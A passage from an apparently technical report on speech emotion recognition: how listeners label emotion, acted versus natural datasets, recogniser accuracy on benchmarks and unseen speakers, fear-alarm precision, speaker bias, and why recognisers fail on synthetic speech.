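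Vote distributions have limits too. With five listeners, one changed vote moves a share by 20 percentage points. Researchers also need the individual votes, which some datasets don't include. A split vote can mean that every listener heard a mixture, or that each was sure of a different emotion. MSP-Podcast helps distinguish these cases by also letting listeners select several secondary emotions from a list of 16. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026) combines these with the main votes, so one person's answer can include both sadness and fear.

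Scales are better at recording strength. MSP-Podcast's listeners rated valence, arousal and dominance from 1 to 7, which can separate cold anger from a furious outburst. But the corpus uses the average rating as its label, and averages can conceal disagreement just as votes do. If one listener rates a laugh as very negative (1) and another as very positive (7), the average is 4, the same as for neutral speech. People also don't agree especially well on scales. Agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1, was 0.508 for valence, 0.441 for arousal and 0.386 for dominance. For the clips the team hadn't preselected for emotion, all three were below 0.23.

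Listeners can also describe an emotion in their own words, but the descriptions are harder to score, and people still disagree when they sort them into categories. In *Emotion Transcription in Conversation* (2026), agreement between annotators who sorted such descriptions was 0.533 overall (kappa) and only 0.233 for disgust.

### Whether a voice reveals a feeling

Even with better ways of recording what listeners hear, the listeners may be wrong about the speaker's feelings. Psychologists disagree about how much anyone can infer from an expression.

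Basic-emotion theorists hold that people evolved a small set of emotions, such as fear and anger, with expressions that others can recognise. Juslin and Laukka apply this theory to the voice. They argue that the bodily changes that make a voice sound emotional evolved to deal with recurring problems, such as danger or loss, and that other people benefit from recognising the emotion quickly.

Juslin and Laukka's best evidence is that listeners recognise emotions in voices from other cultures. They also cite research on children born deaf and blind, who express emotions in largely typical ways even though they can't have copied them from seeing or hearing other people. They admit that there is weaker evidence that each emotion has its own pattern of bodily changes. But they argue that some studies will miss real patterns because such changes are hard to measure, and that it is difficult to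 explain why several studies would find similar patterns if none existed.

Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, they conclude from research on faces that expressions aren't reliable or specific enough to diagnose a feeling across people, cultures and situations. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they feel the emotion, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but they also show anger in many other ways, and they often scowl for reasons unrelated to emotion.

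Acting doesn't always produce standard expressions either. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately reliable and specific expressions. Viewers also judged the faces differently when they knew the scenario.

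The same criticism applies to much of the evidence on voices. An actor asked to sound frightened can use a shared idea of what fear sounds like, and listeners can recognise that idea. The listeners' success doesn't show that frightened people usually sound that way. Juslin and Laukka did find that listeners also do better than chance with natural speech, but they had few such studies to draw on.

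Defenders of the basic-emotion tradition reply that sceptics are attacking too simple a theory. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, the psychologist Jessica Tracy and her co-authors argue that expressions can be meaningful without matching six emotions one to one. They want researchers to study the voice together with the face, head and body. In an earlier reply, the Berkeley psychologist Keltner and a colleague objected that Barrett was undermining the evidence that people everywhere interpret facial expressions in similar ways.

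That last point is about perceived emotion, and the two sides disagree more about felt emotion. Agreement among listeners can support a product that labels a tone as frightened, but not one that labels the speaker as afraid. Barrett and colleagues reviewed research on faces, so their findings don't settle how much a voice reveals about what the speaker feels, but research on voices hasn't settled it either.

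### Acted data for real uses

Many researchers cite uses that depend on real feelings but work with acted speech. *Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 papers on speech emotion recognition and compared the uses they cited with the data they used. The most common aim was to help voice assistants and other interactive systems respond better. Other papers mentioned mental health care, emergency calls or customer service.

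Nearly two thirds of the papers used at least one of the same six datasets, and 35% used no others. The most popular dataset was IEMOCAP, a collection of scripted and improvised scenes, which appeared in 41% of the papers. Four of the six datasets consist of acted emotions, and none of the six was made for interactive systems.

The mismatch was especially clear in health care, which 16 papers gave as a motivation. Eleven of those tested their systems almost entirely on acted speech. A program that recognises an actor's sobbing could easily miss depression in a patient who speaks in a flat voice. The papers also covered a narrow range of emotions. Anger appeared in 76% of all papers, fear in 31% and frustration in only 3%, although frustration is probably one of the most useful emotions for a customer service line to detect.

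Shared datasets let researchers compare their methods directly, and a laboratory test needn't copy every detail of a future product. Wong and colleagues accept this, but they worry about companies treating the results as facts about people's inner states. They cite an analysis of workplace patent applications, many of which proposed using emotion recognition in this way to inform decisions about hiring, firing and calling the police.

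The papers in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, and researchers now have more natural speech available. By 2025, 329 academic groups had signed agreements to use MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech. Researchers therefore depend less on acted recordings, but podcast guests aren't patients or worried bank customers, and listeners still label the emotions.

For interactive systems, Wong and colleagues suggest recording people who believe they are talking to a computer while a hidden person controls its replies. Researchers can do this in a laboratory with the participants' consent. They could ask the participants afterwards how they felt, which would supply the label that most datasets lack.

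## How accurately current systems name emotions in human speech

Labelled emotional speech is scarce, so developers rarely train an emotion recogniser from scratch. They start with a network trained on unlabelled recordings of general speech, then train it on the labelled clips to match patterns in speech to emotions.

### Building an emotion recogniser

Learning from unlabelled recordings is called self-supervised pretraining, because the correct answers come from the recordings themselves. Wav2vec 2.0, a widely used speech network, trains on recordings with short stretches masked, and it has to pick the missing sound from several candidates. The base version trained on 960 hours of speech, while WavLM Large, which many newer recognisers use, trained on about 94,000 hours.

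The pretrained network converts every 20 milliseconds of speech into lists of numbers, one list from each layer. The base version of wav2vec 2.0 supplies 13 lists of 768 numbers, so a three-second clip becomes about 1.5 million numbers. Clips vary in length but a classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the recogniser pools the lists. If *h*₍l,t₎ is the list from layer *l* at moment *t*, *T* is the number of moments and *a*ₗ is the weight given to a layer, then

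$$z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{l} a_l\,h_{l,t}$$

*z* is a single list of 768 numbers, however long the clip is. Training sets the weight of each layer, because some layers carry more information about emotion than others. A half-second sob makes up only 5% of a ten-second clip, so it can be lost when the numbers are averaged over time, unless it also affects the numbers for the speech around it.

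A small classifier then turns *z* into a score *s*₍c₎ for each emotion, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If "You didn't call" scores 2.0 for fear, 1.5 for sadness and 0 for neutral, these scores convert to probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%, and the recogniser outputs "fear". During training, software compares the probabilities with the label and adjusts the classifier, and often the pretrained network too, to reduce the error.

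Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction*, describe a similar system that also uses the speaker's words. A text model processes a transcript, the recogniser pools its output in the same way, and the classifier receives both lists. Using the words is now common among the best recognisers, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a system is good at recognising emotion from the voice itself.

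### Repeated sentences and familiar speakers

With enough training, software can outscore people on acted speech. In *VoxEmo*, Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2-Audio, an open audio language model from Alibaba, on part of Emozionalmente. The model named the emotion the actor had been told to express in 75% of the clips held back from training, compared with 66% for individual listeners. On CREMA-D it reached 91%, compared with 41% for people who heard only the voice.

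But Qwen2-Audio had not become better than people at recognising emotion in general. Before the extra training, it labelled at most 27% of the Emozionalmente clips correctly. The training gave it thousands of examples of actors following the same instructions, while the listeners had none. Alibaba also hasn't disclosed exactly what Qwen2-Audio was originally trained on, so that data may have included some CREMA-D clips.

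Repeated sentences also make acted datasets easier to classify. The actors in CREMA-D say the same 12 sentences in different emotions, so the words don't reveal the emotion, but the repetition removes much of the ordinary variation in speech. A recogniser can learn how one particular sentence sounds when spoken angrily, which is simpler than learning how anger sounds in any sentence.

In scripted scenes, the words reveal the emotion because actors usually perform a given line with the same emotion each time. Pepino, Riera and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features*, tested this on IEMOCAP by dividing the clips into training and test sets in three ways: at random, with different speakers in each set, and with different speakers and different scripts. The text-based system's scores were inflated unless the scripts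 differed. Random division also inflated the audio-based system's scores, but once the speakers were different, separating the scripts made little difference.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) measured how much familiar speakers raised the accuracy of seven published recognisers. They trained each one twice, first with the same speakers in the training and test sets and then with new speakers in the test set. Accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 percentage points with new speakers. The table compares a recogniser built on wav2vec 2.0 with EmoFormer, which had no pretraining.

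| Dataset | Speakers | wav2vec 2.0, familiar speakers | wav2vec 2.0, new speakers | EmoFormer, familiar speakers | EmoFormer, new speakers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| EMO-DB (German) | 10 | 96.8% | 89.9% | 93.4% | 64.2% |
| RAVDESS (English) | 24 | 84.7% | 70.8% | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| SAVEE (English) | 4 | 84.4% | 58.8% | 89.1% | 29.6% |

Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that these systems mostly recognise speakers instead of emotions. That seems too strong, because every actor in these datasets performed every emotion, so knowing who is speaking doesn't reveal the emotion. Knowing how a particular actor sounds when angry helps more, and a personal assistant could legitimately learn this about its owner. Some of the drop has other causes. SAVEE has only four speakers, so testing on a new speaker leaves at most three to learn from. For several of the systems, including EmoFormer, the familiar-speaker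 test also contained altered copies of training clips.

Still, most callers to a phone service are people the system wasn't trained on, so the scores for new speakers are the relevant ones. Having few speakers in a dataset doesn't fully explain the drop, because EmoFormer's score also fell from 80.4% to 49.6% for new speakers on EARS, which has 107 speakers.

### Results on spontaneous speech

*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 93 research teams built emotion recognisers using MSP-Podcast, a collection of podcast speech. People on podcasts don't read from a fixed set of sentences. A good test also uses speakers who aren't in the training data. The contest's test for naming emotions had 400 clips for each of eight emotions, so guessing would score 12.5%.

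The winning entry got 43.2% right. Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *MEDUSA*, built it from 14 models, 12 of which used the words as well as the voice. The contest ranked entries by macro-F1, which penalises a system for ignoring rare emotions. For each emotion, the F1 score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Macro-F1 is the average of these scores over all the emotions, and the winner scored 0.432. Feng and colleagues got above 0.40 with a single system and above 0.41 with three combined, which put them among the top three teams. The best entry in a similar contest a year earlier scored about 0.35, so the field is improving slowly.

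These figures shouldn't be compared with a perfect score, because the listeners who supplied the labels often disagreed. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues kept that disagreement by training their models on each emotion's share of the listeners' votes. When they used single labels instead, macro-F1 fell by about 8% in relative terms.

The mix of emotions also changes the score. Feng and colleagues' three combined systems had an accuracy of 57% on the development clips, but more than half of those clips with one of the eight labels were neutral or happy, and the systems had trained on many examples of both. The training set contained 29,243 neutral clips and only 1,120 fearful ones. This helps explain why the 57% looks much better than the winner's 43%. A developer could truthfully advertise the 57%, even though the system would do much worse on the emotions that customers most wanted it to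 detect.

Results from 2026 show a similar gap between acted and natural speech. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio separately on each of 35 datasets in 15 languages. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.66 on acted speech and 0.40 on speech from podcasts, television and other media. Spontaneity is only one reason for the gap. The media datasets mostly use listeners' votes as labels, while most of the acted ones use the emotion the actor was told to express. *Acoustic and Semantic Modeling of Emotion in Spoken Language* (2026) also cites background noise, a wider range of speakers and large differences in how often each emotion appears.

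Synthetic training speech has the same weakness. *EmoS* (2026) reports a model that scored 83.8% on a synthetic test of emotional understanding, close to human performance, but 62.9% on real speech from YouTube. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 43.3% on the YouTube speech. The YouTube test seems to cover more than naming emotions, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the contest's.

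### Moving to an unseen dataset

A company that buys a recogniser will use it on calls that differ from the data it was trained on. Researchers imitate this with what is usually called a cross-corpus test, in which they train a system on one dataset and test it on another. *SETEAB* (2026) ran this test on 12 pairings of four English datasets, and the best of its four systems averaged 37.5%. In *HyPASE* (2026), a WavLM recogniser trained on MELD, a collection of dialogue from *Friends*, scored 33.9% on RAVDESS, 34.1% on SAVEE and 48.6% on IEMOCAP.

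Average accuracy can hide near-total failure on one emotion. *EmotionAI* (2026) used acted clips from RAVDESS to test a recogniser trained on IEMOCAP. The recogniser correctly identified 87.5% of the angry clips but only 0.5% of the sad ones. The sad actors in RAVDESS sound more agitated than those in IEMOCAP, and the recogniser labelled most of them happy or angry. Simpler systems trained on RAVDESS could identify sadness, so the clips did contain cues to it. The recogniser had learned to associate sadness with a subdued voice, which would be a serious fault in software listening to someone crying loudly.

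According to *Prosody as Supervision* (2026), systems score lower on datasets they weren't trained on because datasets differ in recording conditions, speakers, scripts and mix of labels. Sometimes the emotion categories differ too. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training Qwen2-Audio on IEMOCAP's four emotions made it perform worse on MELD, which also includes disgust, fear and surprise.

Large audio language models can transfer much better. After training on MELD, Qwen2-Audio had a macro-F1 of 0.816 on IEMOCAP, almost the same as after training on IEMOCAP itself (0.824). *HyPASE*'s own method, which also adapts a large audio language model, reached 66.7% on SAVEE, nearly twice WavLM's score. But when Zhang and colleagues trained another such model, Audio Flamingo 3, on podcasts, its macro-F1 on CREMA-D fell from 0.60 to 0.37. A buyer would have to test a system on the buyer's own calls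 to learn which result to expect.

### VocalAffectBench

Most developers of voice products use a commercial model without training it on their own emotional speech data. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems this way on 280 acted English clips, 40 for each of seven emotions. The clips came from 52 speaker accounts and averaged 30 seconds.

Speakers recorded a short script in three different emotions. The script was meant to suit all three, so that the words wouldn't reveal the emotion. A reviewer then removed recordings that were poor in quality or didn't convey the requested emotion. The systems received only the audio. Four of them could follow written instructions or had a comparable way to choose a label. Emotion services with fixed outputs returned their own labels, which the researchers converted to the seven categories.

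Guessing would score 14.3%. The six systems averaged 35.1%.

| System | Accuracy | Recall for fear | Recall for sadness | Recall for neutral | Share of answers that were "neutral" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 44.3% | 32.5% | 70.0% | 75.0% | 36.8% |
| Hume speech prosody | 38.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 85.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Plus | 37.9% | 17.5% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 41.8% |
| Voxtral Small | 34.3% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
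| Inworld voice profile | 28.6% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 97.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 27.9% | 10.0% | 27.5% | 87.5% | 69.6% |

Gemini's 95% interval on the 280 clips is 38.6% to 50.1%, so its lead over the next two systems is uncertain, but it is clearly ahead of GPT-Realtime-2, whose interval is 22.9% to 33.4%.

The six systems answered "neutral" 45.3% of the time, although only one clip in seven was neutral. They recognised 76% of the neutral clips, but only 24% of their "neutral" answers were right. Across the systems, recall was 15% for both fear and surprise, 22% for disgust, and around 40% for happiness, anger and sadness. The systems labelled fearful clips "neutral" 113 times out of 240, so a service that treats "neutral" as "nothing wrong" would miss many frightened people.

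Debaupte and colleagues also merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral, leaving out surprise. Average accuracy rose to 49.2%, and Gemini's to 66.2%. They take this as a sign that valence is easier to recognise, but the evidence is weak. Four of the six remaining emotions are negative, so a program that always answered "negative" would get 160 of the 240 clips right, one more than Gemini did.

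Converting accuracy to the pi index allows a rough comparison with people. Gemini gets 0.83 and GPT-Realtime-2 gets 0.70. Individual listeners scored 0.92 on Emozionalmente and 0.78 on CREMA-D, so the best system falls within the human range on acted speech. But people would probably do better on the VocalAffectBench clips than on CREMA-D, because the clips are long and the reviewer had removed unclear ones. Nobody has reported how a group of listeners does on the same clips.

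The benchmark has several limits. Only one person checked each label, and other people might have heard something different. The speakers all had General American accents and acted the emotions, with no background noise. Converting the labels may also have put some systems at a disadvantage. For Hume's service, "interest" became surprise and "determination" became anger, and both choices are debatable. Debaupte and colleagues work at Besimple AI, a company in this market, which may have an interest in showing that current products need better testing. But they have published the clips and every prediction, so others can check the results. The six systems tested didn't include the newest realtime ones, GPT‑Live and Gemini 4 Live.

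The form of the question may also matter. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus missed most of the fearful clips when it had seven options. In the yes-or-no test by Bartelds and colleagues, the related model Qwen3.5 Omni Flash labelled even a calm caller as frightened every time. The models and clips were different, but a developer shouldn't assume that a system will make the same errors when the prompt changes.

### Fear alarms on a phone line

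The six systems combined answered "fearful" 46 times and were right 36 times, a precision of 78%. One clip in seven was fearful, and precision drops when an emotion is rarer. If a phone service used software that performed like these systems to raise an alarm whenever it detected fear, its precision would be below 78% if fewer than one in seven calls were fearful.

The 36 correct answers came from 240 chances to detect fear, so recall (*r*) was 15%. The 10 false alarms came from 1,439 judgements of other clips, a false-alarm rate (*f*) of about 0.7%. If *p* is the share of calls that are fearful, the share of alarms that are right is

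$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

If 100 out of 10,000 calls are fearful, the software detects 15 of them and wrongly labels about 69 other calls as fearful. Only 15 of the 84 calls it labels as fearful, or about 18%, are labelled correctly.

This estimate is rough even if its assumptions are accepted, because there were only ten false alarms. Chance alone could put the precision anywhere from about 11% to 31%. Pooling the systems also hides large differences between them. Gemini found about a third of the fearful clips, while Hume's service found none.

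Both rates would change on real calls. The non-fearful clips in the benchmark were mostly strong performances of other emotions, which may be easier to mistake for fear than ordinary talk, so false alarms could be rarer in practice. But noise, poor phone lines and naturally high or shaky voices could make them more common. Real fear may also be quieter than acted fear, which would lower recall. If the software judged ten turns of a call separately, with a 0.7% chance of a false alarm each time, about 7% of calm calls would set off at least one alarm. The extra turns would also give it more chances to detect a frightened caller. A developer can adjust the threshold to detect more fear, but this usually causes more false alarms.

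### Differences between speakers

A system can score well overall but do poorly for some groups of people. The best evidence of this is for language. Halmai and Gosztolya (2026), in *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, trained WavLM on about 100 hours of English podcasts and tested it on Taiwanese Mandarin. On the development clips, the correlations between its predictions and listeners' ratings were roughly 0.05 to 0.1 lower than those for a version trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin.

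Adding a little Mandarin training data closed much of the gap. With 10 hours, the English-trained model reached a correlation of 0.62 for arousal on the test clips, slightly better than the 0.61 of the model trained entirely on Mandarin. For valence it needed 20 hours to match the Mandarin model, and both reached only about 0.36. Arousal seems to sound fairly similar in the two languages. Valence was hard even for the Mandarin model, perhaps because WavLM's original pretraining was mostly in English, though Halmai and Gosztolya say this is difficult to verify.

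Results are inconsistent on whether recognisers score higher for women or men. *CO-VADA* (2025) cites earlier work in which they scored higher for women. But in *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), one method did better on women's sadness in one set of results (65.1 against 60.4 for men) and better on men's in another (63.6 against 52.5 for women). Developers can't assume that the result of a bias check on one dataset will hold on another.

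Older people are largely missing from the data. Only 5 of 92 datasets included anyone aged 65 or over, according to a review cited in *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025). Ageing can make a voice rougher or less steady, and a recogniser trained on few older voices might mistake these changes for emotion. *CO-VADA* notes that speech systems make more errors with the voices of children and elderly people, although that evidence comes mainly from work on recognising words.

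Few studies seem to have directly measured how accuracy varies with accent, disability or neurodivergence. Speech systems in general do worse with some accents and much worse with dysarthria, a condition that makes speech slurred or unclear. An emotion recogniser that also uses a transcript could make errors because of both the unfamiliar voice and the wrongly transcribed words. Some autistic people speak with unusually flat or varied intonation, so software might label them neutral when they are upset, or excited when they are calm. Researchers would need recordings of the same people in several emotional states to find out how often this happens.

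## Why producing an emotion is easier than recognising one

When text-to-speech software receives the tag "[angry]", it needs only one way of sounding angry. It can use the same voice and style every time, and it succeeds if listeners accept the result. An emotion recogniser has to handle all the ways people sound angry, in voices that weren't in its training data. It also has to distinguish anger from everything else that can make a voice loud, fast or tense, such as excitement or a noisy street.

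### Working backwards from a sound

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 5% of callers to a phone service are angry, 15% are joyful, 10% are calling from somewhere noisy and 70% are none of these. The table shows how often each group speaks loudly and fast.

| Group | Share of callers | Chance of loud, fast speech | Loud, fast callers from this group, as a share of all callers | Probability of this group if a caller is loud and fast |
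|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Angry | 5% | 80% | 4.0% | 15% |
| Joyful | 15% | 70% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Background noise | 10% | 90% | 9.0% | 33% |
| None of these | 70% | 5% | 3.5% | 13% |

A synthesiser that copies the angry callers produces loud, fast speech 80% of the time. If listeners accept any loud, fast speech as angry, it succeeds 80% of the time. A developer who generates three versions and keeps the best one will succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³ = 0.992).

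A recogniser has to work backwards from the sound to its cause. If *L* stands for loud, fast speech and *c* for each possible cause, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{anger}\mid L) = \frac{P(L\mid \text{anger})\,P(\text{anger})}{\sum_c P(L\mid c)\,P(c)} = \frac{0.04}{0.27} \approx 0.15$$

So the recogniser should assign anger a probability of about 15%, well below that of joy or background noise. The figure is low partly because few callers are angry, but even if all four groups were equally common, it would rise to only 33%.

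A recogniser that always chose the most probable group would label loud, fast callers "joyful" and everyone else "none of these". It would classify 77% of callers correctly, close to the synthesiser's 80%, but it would never detect anger.

In a listening test where half the clips were angry and half were ordinary speech, a listener who heard the same loud, fast clip could be 94% sure that it was angry. The test would have left out joy and background noise, the causes of loud, fast speech that are hardest to rule out on a real call.

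Recognisers can use more than one cue. Suppose that 70% of angry callers have a tense voice, compared with 10% of everyone else, regardless of how loudly or fast they speak. If a caller is loud, fast and tense, the probability of anger rises to 55%. But extra cues can also make synthesis harder. If listeners accept speech as angry only when it is loud, fast and tense, a synthesiser that copies angry callers succeeds 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7). The synthesiser's advantage therefore depends on how demanding the listeners are.

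### Differences in data and scoring

Developers can train text-to-speech software on any clear recording that has a transcript. The software learns to reproduce the recording, so nobody has to decide which emotion it contains. A recogniser needs clips labelled by emotion, and listeners often disagree about the labels.

Developers use labelled clips to improve a synthesiser's control of emotion, but one speaker can supply all of them. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) refined CosyVoice 2 with 10,000 Mandarin clips of one man speaking in five emotions. Listeners' average rating of its emotional expression rose from 3.27 to 3.52 out of 5. A recogniser trained only on one man's clips would probably do badly on other speakers, since Baah-Mensah and Owusu found large drops in accuracy for new speakers even when several people had supplied the training clips.

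Researchers also score production and recognition differently. To test a synthesiser, they may ask listeners which of two clips they prefer, or tell them the intended emotion and ask whether they can hear it. A recogniser usually has to choose the emotion from a list without a hint. Developers can discard a synthesiser's failed attempts before anyone hears them, whereas a recognition test counts every clip.

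### The generative AI paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) describes a similar imbalance in text and images. It proposes that generative models can become very good at producing something without understanding it equally well. People usually have to understand a subject before they can produce expert work in it.

If *g* is performance at generating and *u* is performance at understanding, the hypothesis for a task *t* is

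$$g(\text{human},t) = g(\text{model},t) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human},t) - u(\text{model},t) > \varepsilon$$

Under this hypothesis, if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person should understand that kind of work better than the model does by a clear margin, *ε*. Because the comparison is with people, a model can fit the hypothesis even if it scores higher on understanding than on generating.

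West and colleagues tested understanding by asking models to choose the right answer from several candidates and to answer questions about their own output. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at choosing them. Both models showed this pattern on seven of the datasets. Choosing became much harder when the wrong answers were subtle. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a document every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right.

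The evidence from images was weaker. West and colleagues used Midjourney to make pictures and other systems to interpret them. Midjourney followed descriptions less accurately than the other systems matched pictures to them. The results fitted the paradox only because the researchers assumed that an average person would draw worse than Midjourney. Comparisons between one company's text-to-speech model and another company's emotion recogniser need similar caution.

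West and colleagues suggest that training directly rewards models for reproducing their data, and rewards understanding only when it helps them do that. They also suggest that generation may attract more commercial investment because it is harder for people, and so may be more valuable to customers. Both explanations could apply to voice products, but nobody has tested them there.

Later studies disagree about the direction of the gap. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) had language models write several answers and then choose the best of their own, and found that they struggled to choose well. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images on 646 questions that could be answered in either form. The models usually scored higher on understanding than on generation. Bagel, an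 open model, answered 88% of general-knowledge questions correctly in text and 59% with an image. On image-editing instructions, however, it got 59% right in text and 76% right as an image.

This shows that generating isn't always the easier task for a model, but it doesn't refute the paradox, because the study didn't compare the models with people. Wang, Chen and colleagues also found that teaching a model a new fact in one form often had little effect on its answers in the other. If voice models work the same way, training one to sound frightened may not help it recognise fear in a caller.

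For the paradox to hold for voices, a system would have to express emotion as well as people do but recognise it less well than they do. VOICE-H gives some support to the first condition, since four synthetic voices beat human recordings, although many of those recordings were noisy or flat. Whether systems recognise emotion less well than people depends heavily on the test. On CREMA-D, a model with the right training did far better than people who heard only the voice.

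### A recogniser that fails on synthetic speech

Software that recognises emotion in human voices can fail to recognise it in convincing synthetic ones. Ge and colleagues found this in a study they presented at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They had GPT-4o write 3,028 sentences and had CosyVoice 2 and IndexTTS 2, another expressive open model, speak them in various emotions. Emotion2vec, a widely used open emotion recogniser, did badly on the recordings. The researchers then tested four explanations for its poor performance.

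The first possible explanation was that the speech didn't sound emotional enough. Four annotators removed the clips that didn't clearly express the intended emotion, but Emotion2vec still did badly on the clips they kept. The check was lenient, because the annotators knew the intended emotion and only had to answer yes or no. Someone choosing from seven emotions might have heard surprise in a clip that the annotators accepted as fearful.

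A shortage of training examples for some emotions doesn't seem to fully explain Emotion2vec's errors. On CosyVoice 2's speech, it did poorly mainly on disgust, fear and surprise, which are rare in its training data. But on speech from IndexTTS 2 and two conversational models, it also did much worse on happiness, anger and sadness, which are common in that data.

The sentences might also have been unfamiliar to Emotion2vec. To test this, Ge and colleagues transcribed human recordings from TESS, a dataset in which speakers say the same sentences in seven emotions, and had the synthesisers speak the transcripts. Emotion2vec still did badly.

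The remaining possible explanation was that human and synthetic speech sound different. Ge and colleagues trained one version of Emotion2vec on human recordings and another on synthetic versions of those recordings, then tested both on human and synthetic speech.

| Training speech | Human IEMOCAP | Synthetic IEMOCAP | Human TESS | Synthetic TESS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Human | 71.28% | 49.58% | 99.64% | 15.31% |
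| Synthetic | 55.67% | 89.20% | 15.00% | 91.84% |

Guessing would score about 14% on TESS, so each version was almost useless on the kind of speech it hadn't trained on. The version trained on human speech identified none of the happy, sad, neutral or disgusted synthetic TESS clips. The version trained on synthetic speech identified all the neutral human clips but almost none of the others. Recognisers trained on synthetic speech from projects such as *EmoNet-Voice*, which offers more than 4,500 hours of it, may also do poorly on human speech.

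The fall from 99.64% to 15.31% is an extreme case. The recogniser had trained on other clips from TESS, which has only two speakers and very repetitive sentences. On IEMOCAP, which has more varied speech, the fall was about 22 percentage points. Recognisers can also lose a lot of accuracy when tested on a collection of human speech they weren't trained on, so part of the problem may be that synthetic speech is another unfamiliar dataset.

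Better voices reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Emotion2vec scored 46% on TESS sentences spoken by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS and 64% on those spoken by OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio. On CREMA-D sentences, it scored 33% and 53%, respectively. Both OpenAI models are old now, and the study didn't include Eleven v4 or Google's newest voices.

Ge and colleagues say that other leading recognisers have the same weakness, but their figures are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better on synthetic speech than on human speech, with 72% against 65% on IEMOCAP and 27% against 22% on TESS. C2SER, an open recogniser, did worse on synthetic speech on IEMOCAP (74% against 79%) but better on TESS (55% against 48%). Gemini's low TESS scores suggest that it generally has difficulty reading tone when the words give no clue to the emotion. The large gap between human and synthetic speech may be specific to Emotion2vec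 and similar recognisers.

### Tracing the problem to token prediction

Ge and colleagues next looked for the stage of synthesis that causes the problem. To test the later stages of CosyVoice 2 separately, they replaced the early stages, which produce the speech tokens and the spectrogram, with data from the human recordings.

| What Emotion2vec received | Accuracy on TESS |
|---|---:|
| The original human recordings | 83.93% |
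| Speech rebuilt from the human spectrograms | 82.43% |
| Speech rebuilt from the human speech tokens | 84.07% |
| Speech generated from text | 34.57% |
| Speech generated from text, without weak performances | about 50% |

The human baseline is lower here than in the previous test, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. Emotion2vec can recognise emotion in speech rebuilt from tokens if the tokens come from a human recording, but its accuracy falls sharply when the language model has to predict the tokens from text. CosyVoice 2 got the 34.57% result even though it had the original recording as a reference for the voice and style, and it did worse when the reference came from another speaker. IndexTTS 2 showed the same overall pattern.

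About 15 points of the loss disappeared when people removed the weak performances, so the synthesiser caused that part. The remaining 34 points are harder to interpret. Ge and colleagues attribute them to a mismatch between predicted tokens and those from human speech. But tokens from a recording also preserve the actor's exact timing and intonation, while predicted tokens create a new performance. Emotion2vec might be failing partly because it learned how two particular speakers perform each emotion. The researchers could check this by having new actors perform the same lines.

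Emotion2vec's internal values carry a lot of information about how the speech was made. Simple classifiers using these values told human from synthetic speech 99.8% of the time and identified the vocoder 96% of the time, but identified the emotion only 60% of the time. That lower score still reflects substantial information about emotion, because the classifier had to choose among several emotions rather than between two options, as it did with human and synthetic speech.

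Ge and colleagues tried to make Emotion2vec ignore the source of the speech. They trained a small network on top of it to recognise emotion while preventing a second classifier from identifying the source. In simplified form, the training adjusts the network to reduce

$$L_{\text{emotion}} - \lambda L_{\text{source}}$$

where each *L* is a classifier's error and *λ* sets how strongly the network should hide the source. A low value means that the network retains useful information about emotion but little about whether a person or a particular synthesiser produced the speech.

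The researchers trained on human speech and synthetic versions of two datasets, then tested on synthetic CREMA-D. Ordinary training reached 33% accuracy with synthesisers that were in the training data and 49% with new ones. The researchers call their attempt to hide the source a failure. It did fail with new synthesisers, where six variants scored between 44% and 50%, but with familiar synthesisers all six beat ordinary training, scoring between 41% and 51%. The variants were still far less accurate than on human CREMA-D, where they scored 71% to 73%.

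A larger model did better but still scored lower on synthetic speech than on human speech. When Ge and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an audio language model, on the same mixture, it scored 69% on speech from the familiar synthesisers, 57% on speech from the new ones and 82% on human speech from CREMA-D.

### Recognisers as judges and rewards

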